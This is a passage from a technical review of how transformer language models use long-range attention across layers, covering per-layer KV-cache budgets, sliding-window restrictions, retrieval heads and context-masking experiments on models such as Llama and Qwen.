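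Broad attention in low layers is compatible with the short spans that Sukhbaatar and colleagues found there, because a span measures how far back a head attends, while a cache budget counts how many tokens it needs. Suppose a low head spreads its weight evenly over 8,000 tokens, and a high head puts 90% of its weight on a single token 6,000 positions back. To cover 90% of its attention, the low head needs 7,200 cache entries and the high head needs one, but only the high head needs a long window to do its work.

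Llama's training also differed in not penalizing long spans, so a head could keep spreading its attention even if this helped very little. Both patterns can therefore occur in low layers that make little use of particular distant tokens.

Diffuse attention may explain why the first layer seemed to need so little storage in the Compressive Transformer and so much in Llama. Merging tokens preserves an even average perfectly, but an eviction method has to keep most of the tokens to preserve most of the attention weight. A large budget still isn't worthwhile, because a modest random sample of tokens would estimate the same average quite well.

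Later studies have mostly moved away from the fixed pyramid. *LAVa* (2025) contrasts it with CAKE, which adapts each layer's budget to the input. *MOSAIC* (Kodavanti and Arveti, 2026) used an automated search to set all 32 layers' budgets jointly, based on the model's performance. In Llama-3-8B, the search favoured the middle of the network. Layers 10, 14 to 16 and 20 received more than an equal share in 65–85% of the 48 allocations found for two eviction methods. The median was 32% for layers 0 to 9 and 31% for layers 21 to 29.

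The gains over equal budgets were large on RULER, a set of retrieval tests. With an average of 1,024 entries, the score rose from 85.7 to 93.8 with the SnapKV method and from 44.4 to 62.5 with H2O. On LongBench, the average gains with both methods were below two points. Kodavanti and Arveti chose and scored the allocations on the same examples, which inflates the results somewhat. This is unlikely to explain a gain of 18 points, but it could explain many of the small ones.

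The best allocation also depended on the task. With SnapKV, budgets found for program code did worse than equal budgets on questions about a single document, and vice versa. Allocations transferred much better between eviction methods when the task stayed the same. Favoring the middle layers may therefore be a reasonable default for retrieval in this model, but the evidence does not support one allocation for all uses.

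*SD-Cache* (2026) reached a similar result with a cache that learns how strongly to update its stored entries. The updates were strongest in several intermediate layers. Giving layers 12 to 22 about half of the total budget, with each layer getting 1.5 times an equal share, improved the average score by 0.39 points. Unequal budgets can matter far more when the cache is very small. In *ARC-KV* (2026), replacing tuned budgets with equal ones lowered accuracy on a reading test by 1.7 to 16.2 points, with the largest loss when the cache was cut to 2% of its original size. The tuned budgets differed between heads as well as layers, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from varying them by layer.

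### Storing distant text at lower resolution

Some recent models combine merging with exact access to the original text. The *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a hybrid model that adds a summary token after every eight text tokens. In three of every four layers, the model merges groups of up to 128 summaries into single cache entries, each covering up to 1,024 tokens of distant text. The fourth layer uses the summaries to select blocks of the original text and reads those blocks exactly. With 128,000 tokens of context, the cache is 73.7% smaller than with full attention.

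The second merging happens separately inside each layer, and the merged entries do not pass to the layer above. A designer can therefore choose a different compression rate for each layer, as Rae and colleagues suggested in 2019. The summaries themselves keep the same resolution throughout the network, which is useful because earlier experiments showed that coarser summaries can harm retrieval.

The model also adds log k to the attention score of an entry that stands for k summaries, which multiplies its weight by k before the softmax rescales the weights. Otherwise, merging would shift attention towards recent text because fewer distant entries would remain. A similar effect may have occurred in the original Compressive Transformer, where average attention rose at the boundary between ordinary and compressed memories. Rae and colleagues took this as evidence that the network was preserving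 salient information. But each compressed vector stood for several characters, so some rise would be expected even if no character was more salient than its neighbours.

Another way to save space is to keep every token but describe the distant ones with fewer numbers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Dimensionality for Local and Global Attention*, trained models in which the most recent 128 tokens keep their full width and older ones pass through a narrower vector. The table gives perplexity relative to an ordinary model of the same size, with the narrow vectors at a quarter of full width:

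| Parameters | Only distant tokens narrowed | All tokens narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 99.1% | 103.5% |
| 160 million | 99.3% | 102.3% |
| 410 million | 100.8% | 102.7% |

Three runs of the smallest model gave 99.7% ± 0.6 and 103.8% ± 0.9, so the advantage over narrowing every token is probably real. The local window can be very short. In the 160-million-parameter model, keeping only the current token and the previous one at full width removed about three quarters of the loss from narrowing every token.

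Wang and colleagues also examined an ordinary model with 2.8 billion parameters. They collected what each head retrieved from different distances and counted how many directions were needed to explain 90% of its variation. Explaining it generally took fewer directions at greater distances. This may partly reflect diffuse attention, since averaging many values tends to remove their differences. The stored vectors may vary more than what the heads retrieve.

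These experiments support lower resolution for distant text in general, but they do not show which layers tolerate it best, because every layer had the same window and width. Most of the experiments also used contexts of at most 2,048 tokens. In a test on Llama-3-8B with 8,000 tokens, halving the width for distant tokens lowered the RULER score from 95.0 to 92.8, while a uniform reduction with the same average cache size lowered it to 84.0.

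Another way to compress memories is to store each number in fewer bits. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), Mistral 7B retrieved seven-digit codes from 32,000-token documents equally well with 4-bit, 8-bit and 16-bit keys and values. But removing some dimensions from distant keys could impair retrieval while changing the average prediction loss by less than a thousandth of a nat. The test used only 16 documents, but it shows why good perplexity is weak evidence that compression has preserved a particular name or number.

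Other methods let precision vary with depth. *MultiAlloc* (2026) chooses a base precision for each layer and keeps selected tokens at higher precision. *TriAttention* (2026) computes attention scores with 8 bits for near text and 4 bits for more distant text, and can skip the rest. It sets the boundaries separately for every layer and head. This is safer than using the same boundaries for the whole model, because *Distance-KV* (2026) found that some heads' ability to retrieve a token varied substantially with its distance.

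### One memory for several layers

All these methods still keep a separate memory for each layer. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, replaced them with a single one. Their Feedback Transformer stores one vector per token, a weighted sum of that token's vectors at all layers:

m_t = Σ softmax(w)_l × x_t,l

Here x_t,l is the vector of token t at layer l, and the weights w are learned. Every layer attends to the same stored vectors and uses the same key and value matrices, so the memory shrinks by a factor equal to the number of layers. The lowest layer can also use the top layer's representations of earlier text, which it cannot do in an ordinary Transformer.

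The model did well for its size. With 126 million parameters, it had a perplexity of 18.3 on WikiText-103, the same as that of a Transformer-XL with 257 million parameters and better than the 19.9 of an ordinary Transformer with 140 million. On enwik8, it scored 0.96 bits per character with 77 million parameters.

Fan and colleagues also tried using a single layer's output as the shared memory in a six-layer character model. Higher layers worked better, and the top layer alone came close to the weighted sum. With the first layer's output, the model only matched an ordinary Transformer. This supports the idea that long-range attention in low layers works less well because the memories are poorly processed. The test isn't clean, though, because feedback also makes the network recurrent. Each stored vector depends on the ones before it, so the model can carry out more steps of computation than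 it has layers.

The same dependence slows training, since the first layer cannot process a token until the top layer has finished the previous one. Training ran at 84,400 words per second, compared with 296,000 for an ordinary Transformer. Generation, which is sequential anyway, was more than three times faster. Rae and Razavi took the result as evidence that a model can perform well at test time without many separate long-range memories. They noted that training still has to store every layer's activations. Later cross-decoder designs avoid the feedback by letting upper layers share a cache that lower layers have already produced.

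Looped Transformers can also share one cache across successive passes through the same layers. But *LoopKV* (2026) found that these passes attend to different tokens, and that in each pass only about one earlier token in six receives high attention. If four passes each needed a sixth of the tokens, selected independently, together they would need about 52%. Evicting tokens based on one pass could therefore remove tokens that another needs. LoopKV keeps all the tokens and selects separately for each pass which values to read at 4 bits and which at 2.

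## Restricting one layer at a time in a trained model

Researchers can also restrict some layers of a trained full-attention model to a sliding window and measure what gets worse. The results depend heavily on which layers they restrict, and the important layers are at different depths in different models.

### Why fixed weights change the question

Rae and Razavi's networks could adapt to short memories during training, but a model restricted after training cannot. A trained model may therefore need long-range attention in a particular layer, even if a model retrained without it would perform well.

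Many models direct a large share of their attention to the first few tokens of any text, whatever those tokens are. A sliding window hides these "attention sinks", which disturbs the model even when it needs no information from distant text. In *Sliding Window Attention Adaptation*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave every layer of two Qwen3 models a 2,048-token window during prefill and tested them on questions about long chat histories. Letting the layers also see the first ten tokens raised accuracy from 11.8% to 38.2% in the 4-billion-parameter model, and from 0.2% to 43.8% in the 30-billion-parameter one. Ten opening tokens can't contain many of the answers, so a test that hides them would greatly overstate how much the models need distant text.

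The loss in performance is more informative when the model keeps its attention sinks. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* found that sliding-window models with sinks kept 99% of their performance on short reasoning tasks. On two long-context tests, with a window of 256 tokens and a context of 4,000, they kept only 20% and 25%.

One can test a single layer by restricting its attention to a window while the other layers keep full attention, or by restoring its full attention while the other layers keep windows. The first method misses lookups that another layer can take over, and the second misses lookups that need two layers in succession, since restoring either one alone does not recover them.

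### Scoring layers by answer likelihood

Tang and colleagues took the restoring approach with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which has 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35, and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect 64 examples, each with a prompt of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens and a known answer of at least 20 tokens.
2. Run each example with all 36 layers limited to the last 2,048 tokens and the first ten. This limit applies only to positions in the prompt. Positions in the answer can attend to everything.
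3. Feed in the known answer token by token, regardless of what the model would have written, and average the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of its tokens.
4. Restore full attention in one layer and repeat, then do the same for each of the other layers.
5. Average the improvements over the examples and keep full attention in the layers that improved the answer most.

The score of layer ℓ is

Δ_ℓ = NLL(windows in all layers) − NLL(full attention in layer ℓ, windows in the rest)

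This takes 37 passes per example, or 2,368 in total, and about 15 minutes on four GPUs.

The scores are small, with a maximum of 0.011 nats at layer 15. A difference of that size makes a typical answer token about 1.1% more probable and a 20-token answer about 25% more probable. But the ranking is fairly stable. Seven of the top nine layers stayed the same when 16 examples were used instead of 64.

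Tang and colleagues then tested the selection on LongMemEval, here 500 questions about chat histories that average 24,000 tokens:

| Layers with full attention during prefill | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All 36 | 73.0% |
| 18, every second layer | 65.0% |
| 9, highest scores | 64.6% |
| 9, every fourth layer | 54.2% |
| 9, chosen by attention pattern | 38.2% |
| None | 38.2% |

The last row, which shows a sharper contrast, comes from Yu and colleagues, whose settings Tang and colleagues adopted. The nine layers chosen by attention pattern recovered none of the 35 points lost, while the nine with the highest scores recovered 26. Sampling error is about 4 points either way, so 64.6% and 65.0% are effectively equal, but the highest-scoring layers' 10-point lead over every fourth layer is probably real.

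The high-scoring layers are 1, 3, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 21 and 34. The attention-pattern heuristic gives 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 26, 29, 31 and 33. Only layer 3 is in both lists, fewer than the 2.25 layers that two random sets of nine would share on average.

This study was largely automated, but its human authors checked the references and confirmed that the results came from code that had actually run. The paper still wrongly lists the every-fourth-layer baseline as layers 0, 4, 8 and so on. Yu and colleagues obtained 54.2% with layers 3, 7, 11 and so on. Starting from layer 0 would probably do worse, since all 18 even-numbered layers together reached only 36.0%.

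### The short-prompt control

A layer might score highly because the model is sensitive to any change there, rather than because the layer retrieves distant text. To rule this out, Tang and colleagues recomputed the scores with prompts of 1,500 tokens. The new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.306, and the two shared three of their top nine layers. They took this as evidence that the original scores reflect long-range attention.

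But a prompt of 1,500 tokens fits inside a window of 2,048, so every position can attend to all the earlier ones in either setting. The two settings are therefore mathematically equivalent, and every layer's true score is zero. Any differences must come from rounding and similar numerical details. A ranking of this noise should correlate weakly with any other ranking, including one based on general sensitivity, so the low correlation proves little.

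The scores on long prompts were also 85.6 times larger. This shows that they are well above numerical noise, even though the highest is only 0.011, but it does not show what causes them.

A better control would use long prompts, with the evidence for the answer in the last 2,048 tokens of some and further back in others. A layer that retrieves distant evidence should score much higher when the evidence is further back. Shrinking the window to 128 tokens on the short prompts would also help, because the restriction would then remove some of the context.

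### What the scores leave out

During decode, the model could write up to 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer while attending to any part of the chat history. The test therefore does not impair a late layer that retrieves information during decode, which may be why seven of the nine chosen layers are in the lower half of the network.

Full attention during decode improves results a lot. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the model with full attention in its odd-numbered layers saw its score fall from 65.0% to 25.8% when the other layers used windowed attention during decode as well as prefill. But full attention during decode also limits the savings, because the model still has to store the whole key-value cache. For a single request with 2,000 tokens of output, decode took over 95% of the time, so a faster prefill barely reduced the total.

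Scoring layers one at a time also misses the effects of combining them. On the retrieval tests from RULER, Yu and colleagues' Qwen3-30B scored 1.6 with full attention only in layers 0, 4, 8 and so on, and 35.8 with it only in layers 2, 6, 10 and so on. With full attention in both sets, it scored 85.4, far more than the sum of those two scores. The scoring method may explain part of this difference, if partial retrieval earns little credit. But the difference would also be expected if some layers depend on information that other layers retrieve first.

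The results from the smaller model are another reason for caution. Layers 1, 5, 9 and so on include four of Tang and colleagues' nine layers, while layers 3, 7, 11 and so on include only two, yet the two sets scored about the same (53.2% and 54.2%). *Super Apriel* (2026) avoids single-layer scores by fitting a formula that predicts the quality of whole arrangements, then finding the best arrangement for a given amount of computation.

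### Neighbouring layers can differ sharply

Tang and colleagues tested one model on one benchmark. Yu and colleagues used simpler selections but compared three models. These are their LongMemEval results, all with a 2,048-token window, ten opening tokens and full attention in decode:

| Full attention during prefill | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | 73.0% | 79.2% | 61.0% |
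| Even-numbered layers | 36.0% | 74.8% | 42.6% |
| Odd-numbered layers | 65.0% | 51.6% | 21.0% |
| No layers | 38.2% | 43.8% | 16.8% |

The odd layers are better by 29 points in Qwen3-4B, and the even layers are better by more than 20 points in the other two. Both sets span the full depth of the network, so the difference cannot be explained by whether layers are early, middle or late. It must come from a few particular layers that their neighbours cannot replace.

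Light fine-tuning only partly changed these roles in one experiment. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B for one pass over a set of long documents with the windows in place, updating only small add-on matrices. Before fine-tuning, and without the opening tokens, the model scored 59.2% on LongMemEval with the odd layers and 32.2% with the even ones. Fine-tuning raised these scores to 73.2% and 66.0%. On RULER, however, the fine-tuned model scored 74.0 with the odd layers and only 8.0 with the even ones. The training had mostly restored the model's ability to answer general questions, but it had not moved exact retrieval to different layers.

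### Why attention patterns can mislead

Looking at attention weights is cheaper than measuring loss. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LightTransfer*, calculate what they call a lazy ratio for each layer:

r = (1/n) × Σ (attention from each of the last n prompt tokens to the opening and most recent tokens)

The method averages attention over all the heads in a layer and calculates the share that goes to the first and most recent tokens. A share near 1 means that the layer attends to almost nothing in between, so the method restricts the layers with the highest shares. It selects these "lazy" layers separately for each prompt because they vary.

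Restricting half the layers lowered Mistral 7B's average LongBench score only slightly, from 47.6 with full attention to 47.4, while restricting every layer lowered it to 37.4. Llama-3-8B had a larger drop with half the layers restricted, from 40.8 to 38.7, and scored 36.1 with every layer restricted.

Yu and colleagues tested the heuristic on their three models, using one fixed selection of layers per model instead of a new one for each prompt. Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.8% on LongMemEval when the less lazy half of its layers had full attention, and 20.2% when the lazier half did. In Qwen3-30B, the less lazy half also did better than the lazier half, but no better than the even-numbered layers. In Qwen3-4B, the lazier half did better, scoring 70.2% compared with 54.0% for the less lazy half.

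Averaging over heads is one likely reason. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, of which 31 put 98% of their attention on opening and recent tokens, and one puts 90% on the distant token that holds the answer. The layer's lazy ratio is

(31 × 0.98 + 1 × 0.10) / 32 ≈ 0.95

In another layer, every head spreads its attention broadly and puts 60% of it on opening and recent tokens, so the layer's ratio is 0.60. The heuristic would restrict the layer that retrieves the answer and leave this one unrestricted, though it only computes a broad average. Diffuse attention is common in low layers, as Cai and colleagues found in a Llama model. Five of the nine layers the heuristic chose in Qwen3-4B were layers 2 to 6.

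### Choosing layers while the model adapts

Distillation is a middle option between keeping a model's weights fixed and training from scratch. In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) train a student copy of a model to imitate the original while using linear attention, which relies on a recurrent state. They start with linear attention in every layer, restore ordinary attention in one layer, and train the student again on 700 million tokens. They score that layer by the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which measures how far the student's probabilities differ from the original's. The final hybrid keeps ordinary attention in the layers with the smallest divergence.

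They compared this with other ways of choosing a quarter of the layers, giving every hybrid the same kind of training. The RULER scores were:

| Selection | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.917 | 0.893 |
| Restoring layers, scored by KL divergence | 0.863 | 0.754 |
| Removing layers, scored by KL divergence | 0.826 | 0.495 |
| Even spacing | 0.690 | 0.461 |
| Bypassing layers, scored by perplexity | 0.510 | 0.501 |

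The large gap of 0.26 between restoring and removing in Llama comes from the three layers that differ between their selections. Both selections include layers 2, 5, 12 and 13. The restoring selection also includes layers 8, 14 and 15, while the removing selection includes layers 0, 1 and 10 instead.

Layers 0 and 1 are also a problem for bypass tests, which skip a layer's attention entirely and measure the harm. Li and colleagues ran seven such tests on Qwen2.5-3B, with different tasks and measures, and all seven ranked layers 0 and 1 highest. The restoring method ranked layer 0 nineteenth of 36 and layer 1 last. The rankings probably differ because attention in the lowest layers is indispensable but simple enough for a recurrent state to replace. A bypass test measures whether a model needs attention in a layer, but gives little evidence of whether it needs long-range attention there.

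In *Jet-Nemotron*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) train one network instead of a separate student for every layer. They add a linear-attention path beside the existing attention in each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and switch between paths at random during training, so the trained network can run with any arrangement of the two. They choose an arrangement by beam search, which builds arrangements step by step and keeps the several best at each stage. The chosen arrangement raised their retrieval score from 62.6 to 66.6. Like Super Apriel's method, the search can detect layers that are useful only together, though it does not examine every combination.

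### How far the selections agree on depth

These are the layers that each method selected, counting a quarter of the network where the method gives a full ranking:

| Method | Model | Layers in model | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | Qwen3-4B | 36 | 1, 3, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 21, 34 |
| Lazy ratio | Qwen3-4B | 36 | 2–6, 26, 29, 31, 33 |
| KL divergence | Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 5, 17, 19–22, 25, 32, 33 |
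| KL divergence | Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 2, 5, 8, 12–15 |
| Beam search, for retrieval | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 15, 20 |

Of the 25 layers in the selections based on answer likelihood and KL divergence, 13 are in the middle third of the network, compared with about eight expected by chance. Outside the middle, the selections disagree. The KL method selected seven of nine layers from the upper half of Qwen2.5-3B but five of seven from the lower half of Llama-3.2-3B. The procedure and training text were the same, so the difference is probably due to the models. The answer-likelihood list is harder to compare with the others because it comes from a test with full attention during decoding.

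Keeping full attention in the middle layers does not always work either. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned QwQ-32B-STILL, a reasoning model, with half its layers restricted. When they chose the layers by lazy ratio, the model solved 53.3% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 46.7% for the original model. When they kept full attention in the middle layers instead, it solved 16.7%. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain over the original model is only two problems, but the drop to 16.7% is too large to dismiss.

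Li and colleagues also checked whether the choice of layers depends on what replaces full attention. Switching to a second type of linear attention typically changed two or three of the nine layers chosen in Qwen2.5-3B. The student with the second type did better with the layers chosen using the first type (0.841) than with those chosen using its own (0.692), so at least some of the disagreement came from less reliable selection with the second type.

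### Different tasks, different layers

Gu and colleagues gave full attention to one layer at a time in their combined network and tested it on several tasks. Only two layers were critical for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and only two or three were critical for retrieval. Layers that were critical for MMLU were not necessarily important for retrieval. The pattern for mathematics was more complicated, but most of the layers needed for it were among the top layers for the other two tasks.

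This is good evidence that different tasks rely on different attention layers, but weaker evidence about long-range attention, because MMLU questions are short. If full attention helps on MMLU, it is probably because softmax can pick out one token exactly, which a recurrent state does less well at any distance. Gu and colleagues also ranked layers by loss on MMLU but by accuracy on the other tasks, which could account for some of the difference between tasks.

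Layer rankings can differ even among tasks that all require searching the context. In Li and colleagues' bypass tests on Qwen2.5-3B, layer 20 ranked sixth for looking up a value by its key but thirty-third for following a chain of variable assignments. The restoring method ranked layer 20 first. Hybrids built from the two bypass rankings, with ordinary attention kept in a quarter of their layers, scored 0.754 and 0.478 on RULER.

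The choice of layers matters much less when a task hardly uses distant text. In the same study, hybrids with a single ordinary attention layer came close to the original model on short common-sense questions, and even a 16-token sliding window in every layer gave strong results. On RULER, by contrast, scores rose steadily with the number of ordinary attention layers. Common-sense scores therefore don't help in choosing which layers should keep long-range attention.

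### Retrieval heads

Whole layers may differ so sharply because a few heads inside them do most of the searching. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for such heads with needle-in-a-haystack tests, which hide a sentence (the needle) in a long unrelated text and ask the model for it. A head copies a token if, at the moment the model writes that token, the head attends most strongly to the same token in the needle. Its retrieval score is

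tokens of the needle that the head copied / tokens in the needle

so a head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged this over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They counted a head as a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1. Only 3% to 6% of heads qualified, and between 45% and 73% never copied anything.

Disabling the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50. Disabling 50 random heads did much less harm. The models typically recalled part of the needle when only the strongest retrieval heads were disabled, but gave fluent, false answers when more were. Disabling retrieval heads in Mistral 7B also lowered its score on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. It impaired step-by-step reasoning too, where the model has to refer back to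 the question, but made little difference when the model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

Related models have their retrieval heads in the same places. Retrieval scores in a base model and its fine-tuned or long-context versions had a correlation above 0.8, which helps explain why light fine-tuning did not move retrieval in Yu and colleagues' experiment. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, but their retrieval heads could still lie at similar depths, because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. If 5% of heads were retrieval heads, placed at random within the same third of the layers in every family, the expected correlation would still be only about 0.1.

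Most of the other evidence on depth comes from Qwen models, where retrieval seems to depend on the middle and upper layers. The beam search kept full attention for retrieval in layers 15 and 20 of 28, and most of the heads HydraHead selected in Qwen3-1.7B were in the top ten of 28 layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, however, the layers that preserved retrieval best were around the middle or below it. Retrieval heads therefore seem unlikely to have a single typical depth.

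The copying test can also miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when the answer paraphrases the text, and the heads it finds do not generalise well across subjects (*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, 2025). *DySCO* (2026) therefore selects heads by how strongly they attend from the question to the context in realistic tasks. The two criteria may select heads at different depths. A head that locates the right passage while the model reads the question scores zero on the copying test, because the test counts only tokens that the model writes.

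Such heads may explain why full attention during decoding did not restore retrieval in Yu and colleagues' experiments. Qwen3-30B scored 0.0 on RULER with windows in every layer during prefill. Restoring full attention in the even-numbered layers during prefill raised the score to 85.4. Part of the search apparently has to happen during prefill. Alternatively, the windows may distort the stored keys and values so much that the retrieval heads can no longer match them.

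## The depth by which a model has read its context

Single-layer window tests can show which layers' long-range attention a model cannot do without, but not the depth above which it no longer needs any. If the vectors near the end of the text already contain everything useful from the distant text by layer 20, all the layers above could have short windows. One way to find this depth is to hide the context from every layer above a certain point and see whether the output gets worse.

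### Hiding the context from a layer upward

Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024) did this with translation between English and French. A typical prompt contained an instruction, five example translations and a new sentence to translate. The labels in the prompt did not name the languages, so when there was no instruction the model had to infer the task from the examples. In layer ℓ and every layer above it, a mask hid the examples, and in some runs the instruction too, by adding a term m to the attention score:

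score = q · k + m, where m = −∞ for a hidden token and 0 for any other

Attention worked as usual below layer ℓ, so anything the model learned from the context had to reach the new sentence, or the translation so far, through those layers. Sia and colleagues repeated the test with the mask starting at each layer in turn. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

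While the mask starts in a low layer, the score is close to zero, and moving the start up by one layer hardly helps. Around the middle of the network the score climbs steeply, with jumps of more than 20 points. After that it levels off, and the model translates about as well as it does with no mask. The plateau begins at different depths in different models:

| Model | Layers in model | Start of plateau |
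|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 32 | about layer 25 |
| BLOOM 3B | 30 | layers 15–20 |
| Llama 7B | 32 | layers 13–15 |

These layer numbers are approximate readings from curves. Sia and colleagues compared the ordinary and chat versions of Llama 7B and put the plateau at about layer 18 for translation into French and layer 14 for English. They expected this difference because English dominates the training data. A model that already tends to write English presumably needs less evidence from the context to do so.

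*Where does In-context Learning Happen in Large Language Models?* (2024), by the same researchers, tested newer models. Llama 3.1 8B, which also has 32 layers, reached its plateau at about layer 16 for translation into French and 13 for translation into English. The steep part of the curve accounted for more than 80% of the best score. StarCoder2 3B, a programming model, reached a plateau at layer 19 when writing code. Llama 2, which was poor at this task, improved only gradually as the mask moved to higher layers.

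Sia and colleagues could not explain the differences between models by size or architecture. However, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, point out that GPT-Neo's layers alternate between local and global attention. Fewer of its layers can therefore attend to the start of a long prompt, which could delay the plateau.

### A task is easier to pick up than a sentence

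To test whether the plateau marks the depth at which the model no longer needs any part of the prompt, Sia and colleagues also hid the sentence to be translated, leaving only the translation so far visible above layer ℓ. GPT-Neo and Llama 7B then never matched their unmasked scores, whichever layer the mask started at. With only the context hidden, scores began to improve as early as layer 10. When the mask covered the source sentence but not the examples, Llama 3.1's score began to rise much later than with the examples hidden, and often levelled off only a few layers before the end.

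The examples in the prompt establish that the model should write in French, and the target language stays the same for the whole translation. The source sentence provides a different word at each step, and the model has to work out which source word it needs next before it can look that word up. This supports the idea that searches for specific details happen in higher layers because the queries take several layers to form.

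The plateau is a poor guide to how many layers need access to a document full of facts. Identifying a familiar task takes very little information, and the mask did not hide the model's own output, so the first few French words it wrote were a clue to the task. The prompts were also short by current standards. Adding examples did not move the plateau in GPT-Neo or BLOOM, but the added examples only repeated evidence for the same task.

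The masks may also have made the plateau look later than it was. A mask that covers the opening tokens can remove attention sinks, which lowers scores even if the model has already identified the task.

For tasks like this one, the savings could be large. If the model can ignore the context after layer r, the software can stop processing those tokens there. With n layers and k examples, each about as long as the new sentence, this saves roughly

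(n − r)/n × k/(k + 1)

of the work. For Llama 7B with r = 14 and five examples, that is about 47%.

### When a fact leaves its token

To trace a particular fact through the layers, one can change a distant token's vector at a chosen layer and see whether the answer changes. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) did this in *MicroLens* with Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model. One of their prompts gave five countries with their capitals and then named Russia. They ran the prompt again, replacing Russia with Japan, and recorded the vector at the country's token after each layer. They then pasted one of these vectors into the original run, and all the layers above recomputed their outputs.

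Pasting in the Japan vector at any layer up to 21 made the model answer "Tokyo". From layer 22 on, the answer stayed "Moscow", because information about the country had already reached later tokens. Zahedi and colleagues call this point the handoff.

Layer 22 is the first layer that can read a vector recorded after layer 21, and layer 23 is the first that can read one recorded after layer 22. A change altered the answer when layer 22 and above could read it, but not when only layer 23 and above could. For this question, then, layer 22 was the last at which reading the country's token made a decisive difference. Lower layers may have read the token too, but what they had read did not stop the later change from altering the answer.

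In questions that needed two steps, the handoff came slightly later. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Replacing the vector at "Dallas" with the corresponding vector from a prompt about Oakland changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25. Replacing the vector at the last token changed the answer only from layer 25 on. If the model identifies the state at the city's token before passing information on, the handoff should come later, but the two kinds of question also differed in wording.

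The handoff also shows that information can be present at a token without the model using it there. Zahedi and colleagues used a lens, a method that translates a vector at any layer into the words it most strongly suggests. With it, they found "Texas" both at the city's token and, in higher layers, at the last token. Replacing Texas with another state at the city's token, at layer 21, produced that state's capital in 92% of 40 pairs of questions. The same replacement at the last token succeeded in at most 8%, at any layer they tried, so the model mostly did not use that copy of the state to find the capital. Copying the whole vector at the last token at layer 25 did change the answer, so the information that determined the answer had reached that token by then.

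The prompts were only a few dozen tokens long, well within Gemma 3's 1,024-token windows, so every layer could have read the country or city directly. The experiment therefore shows the depth at which the model reads a nearby fact. A model might read the same fact at another depth if only its full-attention layers could reach it. Zahedi and colleagues also tested only one model closely and kept only questions it answered correctly.

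### Blocking the lower layers as well

Masking the context from the higher layers gives an upper limit on the layers that need it. Finding a lower limit requires masking the context from the lower layers while leaving it available to the higher ones. If a model works normally when only layers 15 and 16 can fetch information from the context, those two layers are enough.

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) applied both restrictions to models doing mental arithmetic. In their main test, Llama-3-8B added three numbers. This model has 32 layers, numbered here from 0. They measured faithfulness, which is the share of the full model's correct answers that the restricted model also gets right.

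When they simply stopped tokens from attending to one another in the lower layers, faithfulness was zero, probably because the resulting vectors were unlike anything the upper layers had received in training. Instead, they replaced each token's vector at the top of the blocked layers with an average. For the number 42 in second place, for example, they averaged the vectors from many sums with 42 in second place and different numbers elsewhere. The averaged vector still reflected the number 42 and the fact that the prompt was a sum, but contained no information about the prompt's other two numbers.

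Llama did not need information about the other numbers through layer 14, but faithfulness collapsed when the blocking extended to layer 15. Mamidanna and colleagues then kept the first 15 layers blocked and also limited the later layers in which the last token could access the numbers. Access in layers 15 and 16 alone was enough for a faithfulness of 0.995. In all other layers, the last token could attend only to itself and the opening token.

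A separate test on the otherwise unrestricted model supported this result. Removing the last token's attention to the rest of the prompt in layer 15 alone caused large drops on all eight arithmetic tasks, and removing it in layer 16 did so on six. Just five of the 64 heads in these two layers were enough to keep 95.5% accuracy on the three-number sum.

Mamidanna and colleagues applied the two restrictions at the same time. This is safer than combining separate results, because when a lookup is blocked in one layer, another layer can do it instead. If heads in layers 8 and 20 can both find the name Marwick in the ferry story, hiding the distant text only from layers 12 and above, or only from the layers below 12, does no harm. Hiding it from both ranges at once would show that the model needs the name.

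Some language models need a wider range of reading layers. Pythia and GPT-J, two older models, needed access over seven and eight layers respectively, and even then kept only 62% and 65% of their correct answers on simple addition. Llama's two layers were enough when the sum was a plain question in words, but faithfulness fell to 0.005 when the same addition was part of a story about two people with cookies. In such a story, the tokens probably have to exchange information earlier, so that each number is linked to the right person before the last token reads it.

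These prompts were even shorter than those in the translation experiments. The same method could be useful for long documents if researchers restricted a trained model's attention to a short window below one layer and above another, kept the attention sinks visible, and moved both boundaries until performance fell. The windows in the lower layers would need similar care to the averages here, because restricting attention can itself distort the vectors that higher layers search.

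### Average distance and the first token

A cheaper way to study reading is to record attention in an unmodified model. For each layer, one can calculate the average distance over which attention operates:

average distance = Σ (weight on a token) × (number of positions back)

and then average the result over heads and positions. A 2019 study by Vig and Belinkov, for instance, found that higher layers attend over a longer range than lower ones.

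Attention sinks can badly distort this measure. A head with nothing useful to retrieve often puts most of its weight on the first token, which is also the most distant, so an idle head appears to have an extremely long reach.

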